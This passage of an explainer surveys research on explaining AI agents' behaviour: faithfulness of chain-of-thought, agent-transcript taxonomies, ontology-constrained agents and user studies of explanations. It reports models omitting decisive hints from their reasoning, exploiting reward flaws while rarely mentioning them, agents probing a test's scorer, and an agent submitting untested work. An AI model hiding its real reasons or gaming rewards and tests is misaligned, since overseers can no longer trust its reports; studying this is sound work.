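Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents built on them often write a few sentences before each action. This text looks like an execution trace in plain English. Unlike the language model in AXIS, which described the behaviour of simulated vehicles, these models are describing their own behaviour, and the addition example suggests that such descriptions can be false.

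Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They asked each question with and without the hint and looked for cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. The hint had apparently caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

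The researchers also trained models on tasks with a deliberate flaw that let them earn rewards without solving the problem. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These were multiple-choice questions, many of which a model could probably answer without written steps. When a task is too hard to do without them, more of the real process may have to appear in the text. The results show that written reasoning can leave out a decisive cause, but they do not give a rate that applies to every task.

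Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" A model sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened with 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet unfaithful much more often, but the two results are compatible. Asking both questions only exposes reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it would miss a model that relied on a hint but answered consistently.

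The hospital could use the same kind of test if a language model planned the robot's routes. Suppose there are two people on route A and the robot takes A. When someone adds a note that the ward manager likes route B, the robot switches to B and writes "A is busy". Everything else is the same in both runs, so the note caused the switch. The written reason doesn't mention the note, but it would sound sensible to the nurse.

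Researchers have also begun to look for the part of a model's activity that can appear in its answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compare this activity with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a model's internal activity affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts that the activity is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*, 2026). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

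Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, explain that the reportable activity occurs in a band of the model's intermediate layers. For an explainer, the useful result is that much of a model's processing may lie outside what it can put into words, whether or not the model is conscious. The two addition paths could be an example, in which case asking the model more carefully would not help. But this is a conjecture about a different model and would need its own test.

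The lens alone also cannot show that a piece of written reasoning is faithful. If the concept "busy" is ready to appear in the robot's answer, the robot can probably write about it, but something else may have determined the route. To find out, the engineer would have to change the activity that represents "busy" and see whether the robot chose a different route.

### Inferring motives from transcripts

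Investigators who have only an agent's transcripts cannot make such changes, so they have to word their conclusions carefully. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation into how a large group of OpenAI agents behaved and reasoned during a test of their abilities. It reported that the agents seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

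METR's explanation is teleological, and the words "seemed" and "mainly" keep its claims modest. Transcripts can show that agents wrote a lot about the scorer and that their actions would help them learn about it. But the experiments with hints show that an agent can leave a cause out of its written reasoning, so a motive that appears often in the text may not be the one that had the most effect. Running similar agents with a full description of the scorer could test METR's interpretation. If the original agents mostly wanted to understand the scorer, the behaviour should become much less common.

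### Sorting what agents do into kinds

An agent may work for hours and produce a transcript that nobody has time to read. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun et al., 2026) introduces Act·ONOMY, a taxonomy meant to make such transcripts manageable. It divides behaviour into 10 actions, such as planning, retrieval, evaluation and execution, and subdivides these into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories.

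To build it, the researchers collected sentences from papers about agents, such as one that describes an agent as checking whether its objectives are complete. They began with 780 sentences from 35 papers, set aside 116 for testing, and removed 99 from off-topic papers, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. The initial categories came from an existing theory of how language agents work. A language model then suggested a category for each sentence, and the six researchers accepted, renamed or rejected its suggestions.

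They tested the categories on the sentences they had set aside. Two of the researchers used 30 of these to clarify the definitions, then independently classified another 20. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model's agreement with one of the researchers was 0.74 for actions and 0.71 for sub-actions. The remaining sentences required no new actions. These are good results, but 20 sentences is a small sample, and sentences from published papers are much tidier than transcripts.

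The researchers also built a tool that uses a language model to label transcripts automatically. They applied it to 100 runs from each of three agents, two of which, HyperAgent and SWE-agent, repair faults in software. Reasoning made up 24.0% of HyperAgent's labels and 15.7% of SWE-agent's, while executing made up 17.3% and 29.5%. The researchers note that the difference may come from how the agents work or from the particular problems in each sample. It may also come from how much each agent writes down, since the tool can only label reasoning that appears in the text.

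In one of its failed runs, SWE-agent wrote that it had made its changes successfully and that testing them would be prudent. It then wrote that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted the work anyway. A person reading only the final result would know that the repair had failed, but not that the agent had recognised the need for a test and submitted its work without one.

Gao and colleagues checked whether this happened in other runs. An agent recognised a limit of this kind and then submitted its work in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. These counts don't establish a link with failure, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if there were no link. They found better evidence for a related difference. In the last three turns, reflection made up 9.5% of the labels in failed runs and 2.8% in successful ones (95% confidence interval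 for the difference, 1.2 to 12.2 percentage points).

"The agent submitted its work without checking it" is an ontological explanation of a failure, because it explains the outcome by classifying the run. Act·ONOMY provides the categories but doesn't state what follows from them. The delivery robot's ontology has an axiom connecting people in a corridor with a busy route, but Act·ONOMY has none connecting unchecked work with failure, so the person reading the labels has to make that connection.

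The labels can also depend on what an agent wrote rather than what it did. In the failed run, the tool labelled the remark that testing would be prudent as a form of "evaluating", although the agent never ran the test. If the delivery robot wrote "I should check that B is open" and then drove down B without checking, a similar label would be misleading. Gao and colleagues consider their tests sufficient to compare broad profiles of agents, but say that the finer categories need further validation before they are used for diagnosis. They would also like to link the categories to activity inside the model, for example by looking for internal signs of planning when an agent's text suggests planning.

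### Agents derived from an ontology

In the tray-inspection experiment, the robot's ontology described runs that had already finished. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proposes writing the ontology before the agents exist and deriving the agents from it, so that its rules limit what the agents can do. A human expert first describes the things in a domain, the processes they go through and the rules that apply. A language model then uses this description to define a set of jobs for agents.

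To define the jobs, the model lists the information each process must read or change, groups the processes that need much the same information, and creates one role for each group. Each agent can see only the information its role requires. The model also extracts the invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Some come from policies, such as a spending limit, and others from preconditions, such as requiring developers to release a fix before anyone publishes details of a security flaw.

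The resulting agents run in an architecture called Agentic Redux, in which they can propose changes but not make them. A central program, the meta-agent, checks each proposal against the invariants and carries it out or rejects it. The meta-agent does not need a language model because it only works through a checklist.

Sterling illustrates the need for the meta-agent with two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One can spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but if neither agent knows about the other's purchase, together they spend $105,000. The meta-agent can see the whole budget, so it would refuse whichever proposal came second.

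The five delivery robots that blocked the service corridor had a similar problem. Suppose the hospital's ontology now includes the rule that no more than two robots may be in that corridor at once. All five robots propose to take route B. The meta-agent approves the first two and refuses the other three, because any of them would be a third robot in the corridor. The log records each decision and the invariant behind each refusal. If the nurse asks why the third robot is still at the junction, the explainer can answer that the corridor already had two robots in it, the most the hospital's rule allows. This explanation is ontological, and it is faithful because the meta-agent used the rule to make the decision.

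Sterling proves two main theorems about systems of this type. The first is that if every invariant holds at the start, they all hold in every state the system can reach. This is true whatever the agents propose, even if a language model invents facts or someone deliberately manipulates it. To prove this, Sterling treats the language model's responses as an arbitrary sequence of inputs and shows that the meta-agent blocks every forbidden change, whatever the sequence. The second theorem is that the log gains exactly one entry for each decision and that nobody can alter an entry afterwards.

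The guarantees depend on the invariants being correct. If the hospital meant to allow two robots but someone typed 12, the meta-agent would enforce a limit of 12. Sterling recommends that an expert follow the main subject of the ontology, such as a patient, through every stage and look for forbidden changes that no invariant would prevent, though even a careful expert could miss one.

The theorems also do not guarantee that the information is true. If a sensor fails to detect a robot in the corridor, the meta-agent will admit one too many while its records show that the rule holds. Sterling leaves it to other software to record outside events accurately, and recommends additional safeguards because real programs contain bugs even when the design is correct. Sterling states that the proofs extend to a version with a human supervisor, but also allows people to approve changes that violate an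 invariant. The log can then show who made the exception, but the invariant no longer always holds.

The method for deriving the agents has less support than the architecture. Sterling has used the method in seven domains, including medical billing and the disclosure of security flaws, and reports that language models apply it well. The paper does not compare the derived agents with ones that engineers designed by hand.

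The log shows why the meta-agent allowed or refused a change, but not why an agent proposed it. If a language model chose route B for the third robot because of the note about the ward manager, the log would contain only the proposal and the refusal. Finding the cause would require an experiment on the model, such as running it again without the note.

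## What people understand and prefer

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who hears it. Suppose the delivery robot tells the nurse that it took route B because A is a busy route. She may like this answer, trust the robot more, feel that she understands it, or get better at predicting which route it will take tomorrow. Any of these can happen without the others, but studies often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

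### Four outcomes and how to measure them

Researchers measure how much people like an explanation by asking them to rate how satisfying or complete it is, usually on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, or to rank several explanations.

To measure trust, researchers ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I can count on it to be correct all the time", or watch whether people follow the agent's advice. A higher score is not always better. For example, a nurse should not trust a robot that is working from last week's forecast. Some questionnaires therefore ask whether an explanation helps people judge when to trust the agent.

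Researchers usually measure felt understanding by asking people to rate their own understanding, and the wording of the question matters. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), participants rated how well they understood the information in an explanation of a robot's route, and how much they trusted it to be correct. Both questions are about the explanation rather than the robot. The nurse could understand and believe the sentence "A is a busy route" without knowing what the robot would do if both routes were busy.

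Prediction is the only one of the four with right answers. A researcher could ask the nurse which route the robot will take when three people are on A. The correct answer is A, because its cost would be 5.5, lower than B's cost of 6.

Researchers can also test explanations by asking people to work out an agent's goal from them. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants saw explanations of game-playing agents and chose which of four goals each agent had, such as surviving, eating dots or losing a life. With one type of explanation, 53% of the answers were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With another, called SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. The SARFA explanations led people to particular false beliefs, which a satisfaction rating could easily have missed.

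People mostly want to predict an agent because they have something to decide, so *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) judges explanations by how much they improve decisions. It reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people classify texts, in one case to spot deception. The explanations could improve participants' performance much more in one task than in the other. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. The nurse probably already knows that the main corridor is busy at ten, so she may gain more from hearing that the robot uses Monday's forecast.

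### How people explain a car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked one group of people to explain what a car had done and another group to rate the explanations. Gyevnar also led the work on AXIS, but people wrote all the explanations in this experiment.

The researchers made 14 animated videos, each 5 to 15 seconds long, that show a blue car from above. In one, the car turns right at a building that blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child appears from behind a truck.

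Each of the 54 writers watched seven of the videos, knew where the car was heading, and responded to four prompts about each video. Another 382 people each rated 13 of the explanations for a single video. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how satisfying it was, how complete it was, and whether it had enough detail. These three scores were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into one measure of quality. Raters also said whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the car.

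The table gives the results as regression coefficients, with the counterfactual prompt as the baseline and 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Prompt | What the writer had to do | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | Say why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) | +0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Mechanistic | Say how the scenario influenced the car to act this way | +0.10 (0.05 to 0.14) | +0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) |
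| Counterfactual | Describe changes that would make the car act differently | Baseline | Baseline |
| Descriptive | Describe what the car did | Not rated | Not rated |

People therefore rated teleological and mechanistic explanations about equally, and both higher than counterfactual ones. The differences between types are small, whether one reads the coefficients as points on the scale or as standard deviations, and much smaller than the differences between good and bad explanations of the same type. For the video with the crossing, a teleological explanation about obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe averaged 4.8, while "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06. The mechanistic examples for this video ranged from 2 to 4.78.

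Counterfactual explanations received lower ratings even though they were the longest, at about 25 words on average, and raters generally preferred longer explanations. The prompt may be partly responsible. Writers had to change the scenario, but raters then judged how well the result explained "why the self-driving car behaved as it did". Someone who writes "if there were no pedestrians, the car could have sped up" has followed the prompt but leaves the reader to work out the reason. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that another form of counterfactual, "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", gives the reason much more directly.

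Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals. In one by Celar and Byrne, an algorithm decided whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied with "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with "drinking 5 units caused the person to be above the limit". Gyevnar and colleagues say counterfactuals are also better at helping people predict what a system will do. They suggest that a car in traffic is complicated enough for people to think of it as an agent with goals, which makes a simple "if" statement less satisfying. If so, the delivery robot may be more like the alcohol test, because it has one formula and two routes.

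The researchers base their main claim about goals on a different analysis. Raters also scored how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with other road users' actions, and with the road layout or traffic laws. The researchers built a statistical model that predicted quality from these scores and several other features, then removed one score at a time to see how much worse the model fitted. They measured fit by the Akaike information criterion, which is lower for a better fit. It was 14,262 without the score for goals, 14,139 without the one for layout and laws, and 14,108 without the one for other road users. Removing the score for goals worsened the fit most, so it was the best predictor of quality. It was also the best predictor of trust.

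This evidence is weaker than a comparison of prompts because the same person gave both scores. A rater who liked an explanation for some other reason may also have given it a higher score for covering the car's goals. Gyevnar and colleagues controlled the prompts, and asking for a goal produced no better explanations than asking for an influence.

The writers readily mentioned goals, though. When the prompt asked only for a description, 38% of responses contained phrases such as "in order to" or "waited to". Of the explanations that people rated, 73% combined at least two types, which may be one reason the prompts made so little difference.

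### Does it matter that the driver is a machine?

Half of the writers read that the blue car was a "self-driving car" and the other half read only that it was a "car". The wording made no significant difference to the quality of their explanations (p = 0.44) or to how much the explanations seemed to deal with goals (p = 0.40). Both Bayes factors were 0.02, meaning the data were about 50 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one, which is much stronger evidence of no difference than a non-significant result alone.

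People therefore explain a machine's driving by its goals about as willingly as they explain a person's. The experiment does not show that listeners treat the two alike, because the raters' questions always called the vehicle a self-driving car. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that there is "no penalty" for explaining artificial agents by their purposes, but showing this would have required telling some raters that a person was driving.

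People also expect robots to explain themselves in terms of mental states. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations that people expected from a robot mentioned what it perceived, wanted or thought. Very few mentioned feelings or choices. Only two stated an alternative action, which is a little surprising because the nurse's question was about an alternative and many researchers hold that explanations are contrastive. People may leave the alternative unsaid when they think it is obvious.

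### The phone that bought a bus ticket

Goals were much less popular in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023). Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that knows its owner gets home by walking, cycling or catching the bus. One day SAM buys a bus ticket without asking. The owner, who usually walks or cycles, is surprised and presses a button marked "please explain".

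SAM's explanation can have four ingredients:

- **Beliefs:** no bicycle was available, but money was.
- **A valuing:** the bus is quicker than walking, and SAM believes that speed matters most to its owner.
- **A link:** SAM had to buy a ticket so that its owner could take the bus.
- **A desire:** SAM wanted to allow its owner to catch the bus.

Everyone saw five explanations made from these ingredients. They rated from 1 to 7 how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each one was, then ranked all five. From the rankings, Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated how much each ingredient changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by 11, beliefs by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link cut them to 0.31 of what they would have been. Multiplying the effects together gives the odds for each explanation relative to an imaginary one with no ingredients:

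| Ingredients | Relative odds |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | 25 |
| All four | 13 |
| Valuing only | 11 |
| Beliefs and desire | 3.9 |
| Beliefs only | 2.3 |

The first explanation was significantly more popular than the rest. The next two did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did the last two.

Participants may have preferred SAM's valuing because it answered the owner's question, which was why SAM had chosen the bus. The valuing was the only ingredient that compared the bus with walking, whereas the desire, "to allow you to catch the bus", presupposes that choice. Participants might have been less impressed by a valuing such as "I prefer the bus".

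This also makes the result easier to reconcile with the driving study. Under that study's definition, "the bus is quickest, and speed matters most to you" would be teleological, because it cites what SAM was trying to achieve for its owner. Mentioning a goal seems to help when the goal distinguishes the chosen action from the alternatives. This fits the low ratings people gave to the overall goal alone in the kitchen-robot study.

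The unpopularity of links is harder to interpret because only the longest explanation had one. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge that people may have disliked its length instead.

The researchers also found a moderate correlation (0.46) among 74 people between trust in SAM and general trust in technology. They take this as encouraging because it leaves room for explanations to affect trust. But their trust question asked whether people trusted SAM because it could explain itself. Someone who trusted SAM for another reason, or who liked the explanation but didn't trust SAM, would have had trouble answering.

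The experiment used only one imaginary purchase and did not ask participants to predict what SAM would do next. A participant who had learned that SAM prioritized speed could have predicted that it would choose the bicycle if one were available and faster than the bus. This would have been easy to test.

### How much to explain

SAM made one decision, but an operator watching ten delivery drones may receive explanations from all of them at once. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues tested whether filtering these explanations helps. Each drone gave its explanations a priority, and an assistant program passed on only those above a fixed threshold. Typical explanations were that a certain drone should carry a certain package, or that it could not deliver a package because it was damaged.

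The researchers showed a simulation of the drones to 27 students, of whom 11 saw no explanations, 8 saw all of them and 8 saw the filtered ones. Students who saw either type of explanation rated their understanding higher than those who saw none (medians of 4 and 3 out of 5, p = 0.018). They also agreed more that watching once was enough to understand the simulation (medians of 4 and 2, p = 0.029).

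The case for filtering is much weaker. Students who saw every explanation were more likely than the filtered group to say that the final sequence, with its ten drones, had too many details (medians of 3.5 and 2.5, p = 0.044). But they also tended to agree more that watching once was enough (medians of 4 and 3, p = 0.058). So they found the full explanations excessive but, if anything, felt they understood more from them, yet the researchers consider their hypothesis that filtering improves understanding proven. With eight people in each group, neither result is secure.

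*The Quest of Parsimonious XAI* (Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, 2021) describes a later, larger experiment, with 90 volunteers divided into three groups of 30. The first group had the fixed filter. The second had an adaptive filter, which removed more when there was more to report. The third had the adaptive filter and also received contrastive explanations when something unusual happened, such as a drone ignoring a nearby package because it had to recharge.

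| | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own understanding (1–5) | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| Enough detail in last sequence (1–5) | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Packages delivered (true number: 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Problems that occurred (true number: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

The last two rows are the average of participants' estimates after watching.

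The third group rated its understanding one point higher than the first (p < 0.001). It is unclear how much the contrastive explanations contributed, because the filter also differed between these two groups. The second and third groups had the same filter, and their ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.156).

Trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups, unlike in Winikoff's comparison of contrastive explanations with full ones. Mualla and colleagues suggest that trust takes longer than a single session to develop, or that explanations can be too simple to build it. The third group also rated the drones' behaviour as slightly less predictable than the first group did (p = 0.084). This may be chance, but feeling that one understands a system is different from feeling that one can predict it, and people who have heard about flat batteries and damaged packages have good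 reason to expect surprises.

The estimates are the closest this experiment comes to an objective test of understanding. The third group was the most accurate but still missed about a third of the problems, despite rating its understanding at 4.23 out of 5. Mualla and colleagues infer that people overestimate how much they understand. They may be right, but counting is a poor test of understanding. Someone could know how the drones share out work without noticing how many packages they delivered, or get the number right without understanding anything. The researchers did not test whether the differences in the estimates were statistically significant.

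So there is some evidence that adapting the amount and type of explanation to the situation makes people feel better informed, but none that it would help them operate the drones better.

### Comparing ontological and mechanistic explanations

None of these experiments gave ontological explanations to some people and mechanistic ones to others. A brief search found no experiment that did this with explanations of an autonomous agent. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* compares the wording of ontology-based explanations before and after rewriting, but does not compare their effect on listeners.

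*Towards an Ontology of Human Explanations of Robotic Behavior*, by Rausa, Augello and Lieto, presents an ontology of the explanations people give for what robots do. It sorts them into types such as mechanistic, functional and teleological, partly by keywords such as "gears" or "goal". A program could use the ontology to recognise a mechanistic explanation, but the paper doesn't test whether anyone benefits from one.

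The driving study comes closer than its labels suggest. Its "mechanistic" explanations are causal, but they cite outside influences on the car, such as pedestrians at the crossing, and none describes internal workings such as a planner or a sensor reading. Some could equally be ontological. For example, one writer explained a right turn by saying the road markings meant that the main road continued that way. The score for road layout and traffic laws probably captures much of this kind of content, and it predicted quality slightly better than the score for other road users' actions. This suggests that people value information about the type of situation a car is in. The study can't show whether they would value it more than an account of the car's workings, because none of the explanations included one.

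*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) measured how a robot's explanations of its workings affected people's decisions. Participants visited 45 locations with a robot. At each one, the robot assessed whether the location was dangerous, and the participant decided whether to wear protective gear. One version of the robot gave only its assessment. A second also gave its reasons, such as "My NBC [nuclear, biological and chemical] sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." A third gave its reasons and also explained how it was learning, for instance by saying that it had updated its model after a result. People with the third version made significantly more correct decisions than people with either of the others.

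The second robot's explanation is partly ontological, since it classifies a place as dangerous because of what is there. The third robot added a mechanistic statement, and people's decisions improved. Perhaps they learned to discount its early assessments and rely on later ones. However, the third robot also said more than the second, so the extra information in general may have helped. The experiment had no group that heard only about the learning.

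A direct comparison could use the delivery robot. One group would be told that it avoids busy routes, and that routes past waiting rooms are busy. A second would be told that it takes the route with the lower total, which is the route's minutes plus half a point for each person forecast to be on it. A third would get no explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) is a good guide to what to measure. It randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and has separate hypotheses about whether they could find the causes of an agent's failures, how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the agent and how much mental effort they needed.

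A researcher could make either kind of explanation look better by choosing which test question to ask. If the visitors stayed at home but the forecast was still six, the second group could work out that the robot would take B, while the first would probably expect it to take A. If the hospital opened a new route past a waiting room, the first group could guess that the robot would avoid it, while the second would have no forecast to put into the formula.

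### Matching the explanation to the person

People use explanations for different purposes, so a single best kind of explanation might not be very useful. Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, argue that making a system intelligible matters only as far as it helps people reach their goals. They distinguish three groups by those goals: affectees, whose lives the system affects but who don't operate it; users, who apply the system to a task; and engineers, who design or change it.

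For the delivery robot, their proposal would look like this:

| Group | What they need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affectees, such as a visitor in the corridor | Which inputs would change the result (difference-making intelligibility) | With three people or fewer on A, the robot would come this way |
| Users, such as the nurse | What the system is for and when it works (function-based intelligibility) | The robot trades speed against crowds, and relies on a forecast that may be out of date |
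| Engineers | How the internal process produces the result (causal-process intelligibility) | The planner multiplies the forecast by 0.5, adds the minutes and compares the totals |

A person affected by the system does not need to know how it calculates its answer. For example, many different programs can compute x² − y², and for someone who can only change x or y, it does not matter which one is running. Engineers need the most information, but they have the training to follow it.

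An end user in the nurse's position probably benefits most from an ontological explanation together with the robot's purpose. She has to recognise situations in which the robot is suitable, and "A is a busy route" or "this is an emergency delivery" places a situation in a category she already uses. Function-based intelligibility differs from an ontological explanation because it also covers what the system is trying to do, but it depends on knowing which kinds of situation the system can handle. The developer needs a mechanistic explanation. If the robot keeps taking the wrong route, knowing that A is busy won't help the developer find a mistake in the cost formula.

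Accident investigators, whom Zhou and Danks do not discuss, are a good test of their scheme. Suppose the delivery robot knocks over a ladder in the service corridor, and a cleaner falls. A trace might show that the camera registered the ladder, the classifier labelled it as part of the wall, and the planner therefore did not brake. The investigator needs this mechanistic explanation to establish what happened, and an ontological one to establish what should have happened, for example that a ladder with someone on it is a work area and that robots have to stop at work areas. If the robot's ontology had no category for work areas, correcting the classifier would not be enough. She could rerun the robot's approach with the ladder labelled correctly to find out whether that would have prevented the accident.

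The investigator also needs a more accurate explanation than the nurse does. A rough account may be enough for the nurse to plan her morning, but the investigator may have to say who was responsible, and a reconstruction that is only plausible could lead the investigator to blame the wrong person.

By Zhou and Danks's definition, an outside investigator counts as an engineer, even if she has never written a program, because she wants to understand the robot's inner workings. This undermines their reassurance that companies can keep their internal processes confidential because only engineers need to know about them. The investigator needs to know about them but doesn't work for the company, so the hospital would do well to secure access to the traces before it leases a robot.

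One person can also move between groups. Rausa and colleagues give the example of a chameleon changing colour. Someone who wants to know what the change is for can be told that it hides the chameleon from predators, while someone who wants to know how it happens needs to hear about skin cells responding to nerves and hormones. The nurse may be content with "A is a busy route" on most days but want the mechanism when the medicine arrives late. An explainer could let her ask for the kind of explanation she wants instead of choosing one based on her job title.

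Zhou and Danks base their conclusions on argument rather than an experiment. They also warn against measuring intelligibility by asking people whether they understand a system, because it can seem intelligible to someone who could not use it properly. Conversely, a nurse who has learned from long experience when to send the robot and when to go herself understands it in the sense that matters to her, even if she can't put it into words.

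### When people like an unfaithful explanation

People often like explanations that cite goals, whether or not the goals are real. The people who wrote explanations in the driving study had only watched animations, so they could not know what had produced the car's behaviour, but raters still gave the best of their explanations nearly full marks. If developers choose explanations by such ratings, they may end up with agents that give plausible explanations instead of accurate ones. Language models can already do this, since their written reasoning sometimes omits the decisive cause but still sounds plausible.

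People also seem to expect agents to have some goals more than others. In one set of 400 answers in the goal-identification study, participants chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times. The researchers suspect that people preferred to believe the agents were trying to survive. People with this preference would be inclined to accept an explanation that gave an agent a sensible goal, even if the agent had been trying to lose.

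One argument for explaining behaviour by goals is that goals can still predict it when the details change. If someone intends to drive home and the usual road is closed, they will take another. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest this may be why people like teleological explanations. But they measured only opinions, so they leave open whether such explanations help people predict what a self-driving car will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, agree that beliefs and goals are the most natural terms for predicting an agent. They also prove that behaviour alone allows only limited predictions about what an agent will do in new environments, even if we assume that a model of the world guides it. For example, a goal that fits everything the robot has done so far may fail to predict what it does in a new building.

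Zhou and Danks argue that a false statement can make a system more intelligible if it helps people reach their goals. A simplification may leave out details that never matter to listeners, and its errors are harmless if they concern only situations they never encounter. Zhou and Danks still recommend true statements as the default.

"The robot took B to avoid disturbing patients" is a false statement of this kind, because the robot stores nothing about disturbance. The explanation works well for the nurse during the day, since crowded corridors are also the ones where a robot gets in people's way. At night nobody is walking along route A, so its cost is 4 and the robot takes it. If route A passes the open doors of a ward, the robot will drive past sleeping patients, and the nurse will have had no warning. Zhou and Danks's condition then fails, because she has met the case in which the simplification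 is wrong. Whoever writes the explanation has to understand the mechanism well enough to know where the explanation goes wrong and whether the listener will meet those cases.

Their defence also does not cover questions of blame. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could describe an accident in terms of what the car wanted, which would draw attention away from the car's designers. Familiar words can also have this effect unintentionally, when they lead people to think of a machine as human.

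An explanation may be able to cite a goal and still be true if it says whose goal it is. In an example from Gyevnar and colleagues, a bank's program refuses someone credit. The bank wants to protect its money, though the program doesn't, and the applicant can reasonably expect to hear about that purpose. The delivery robot could similarly say, "The hospital wants me to keep out of patients' way, so I count the people on each route, and there were six on A." This gives the nurse a purpose without inventing one for the robot, and she can use the count to work out what to expect at night. An experiment could test whether people would like this explanation as much as "I didn't want to disturb anyone."
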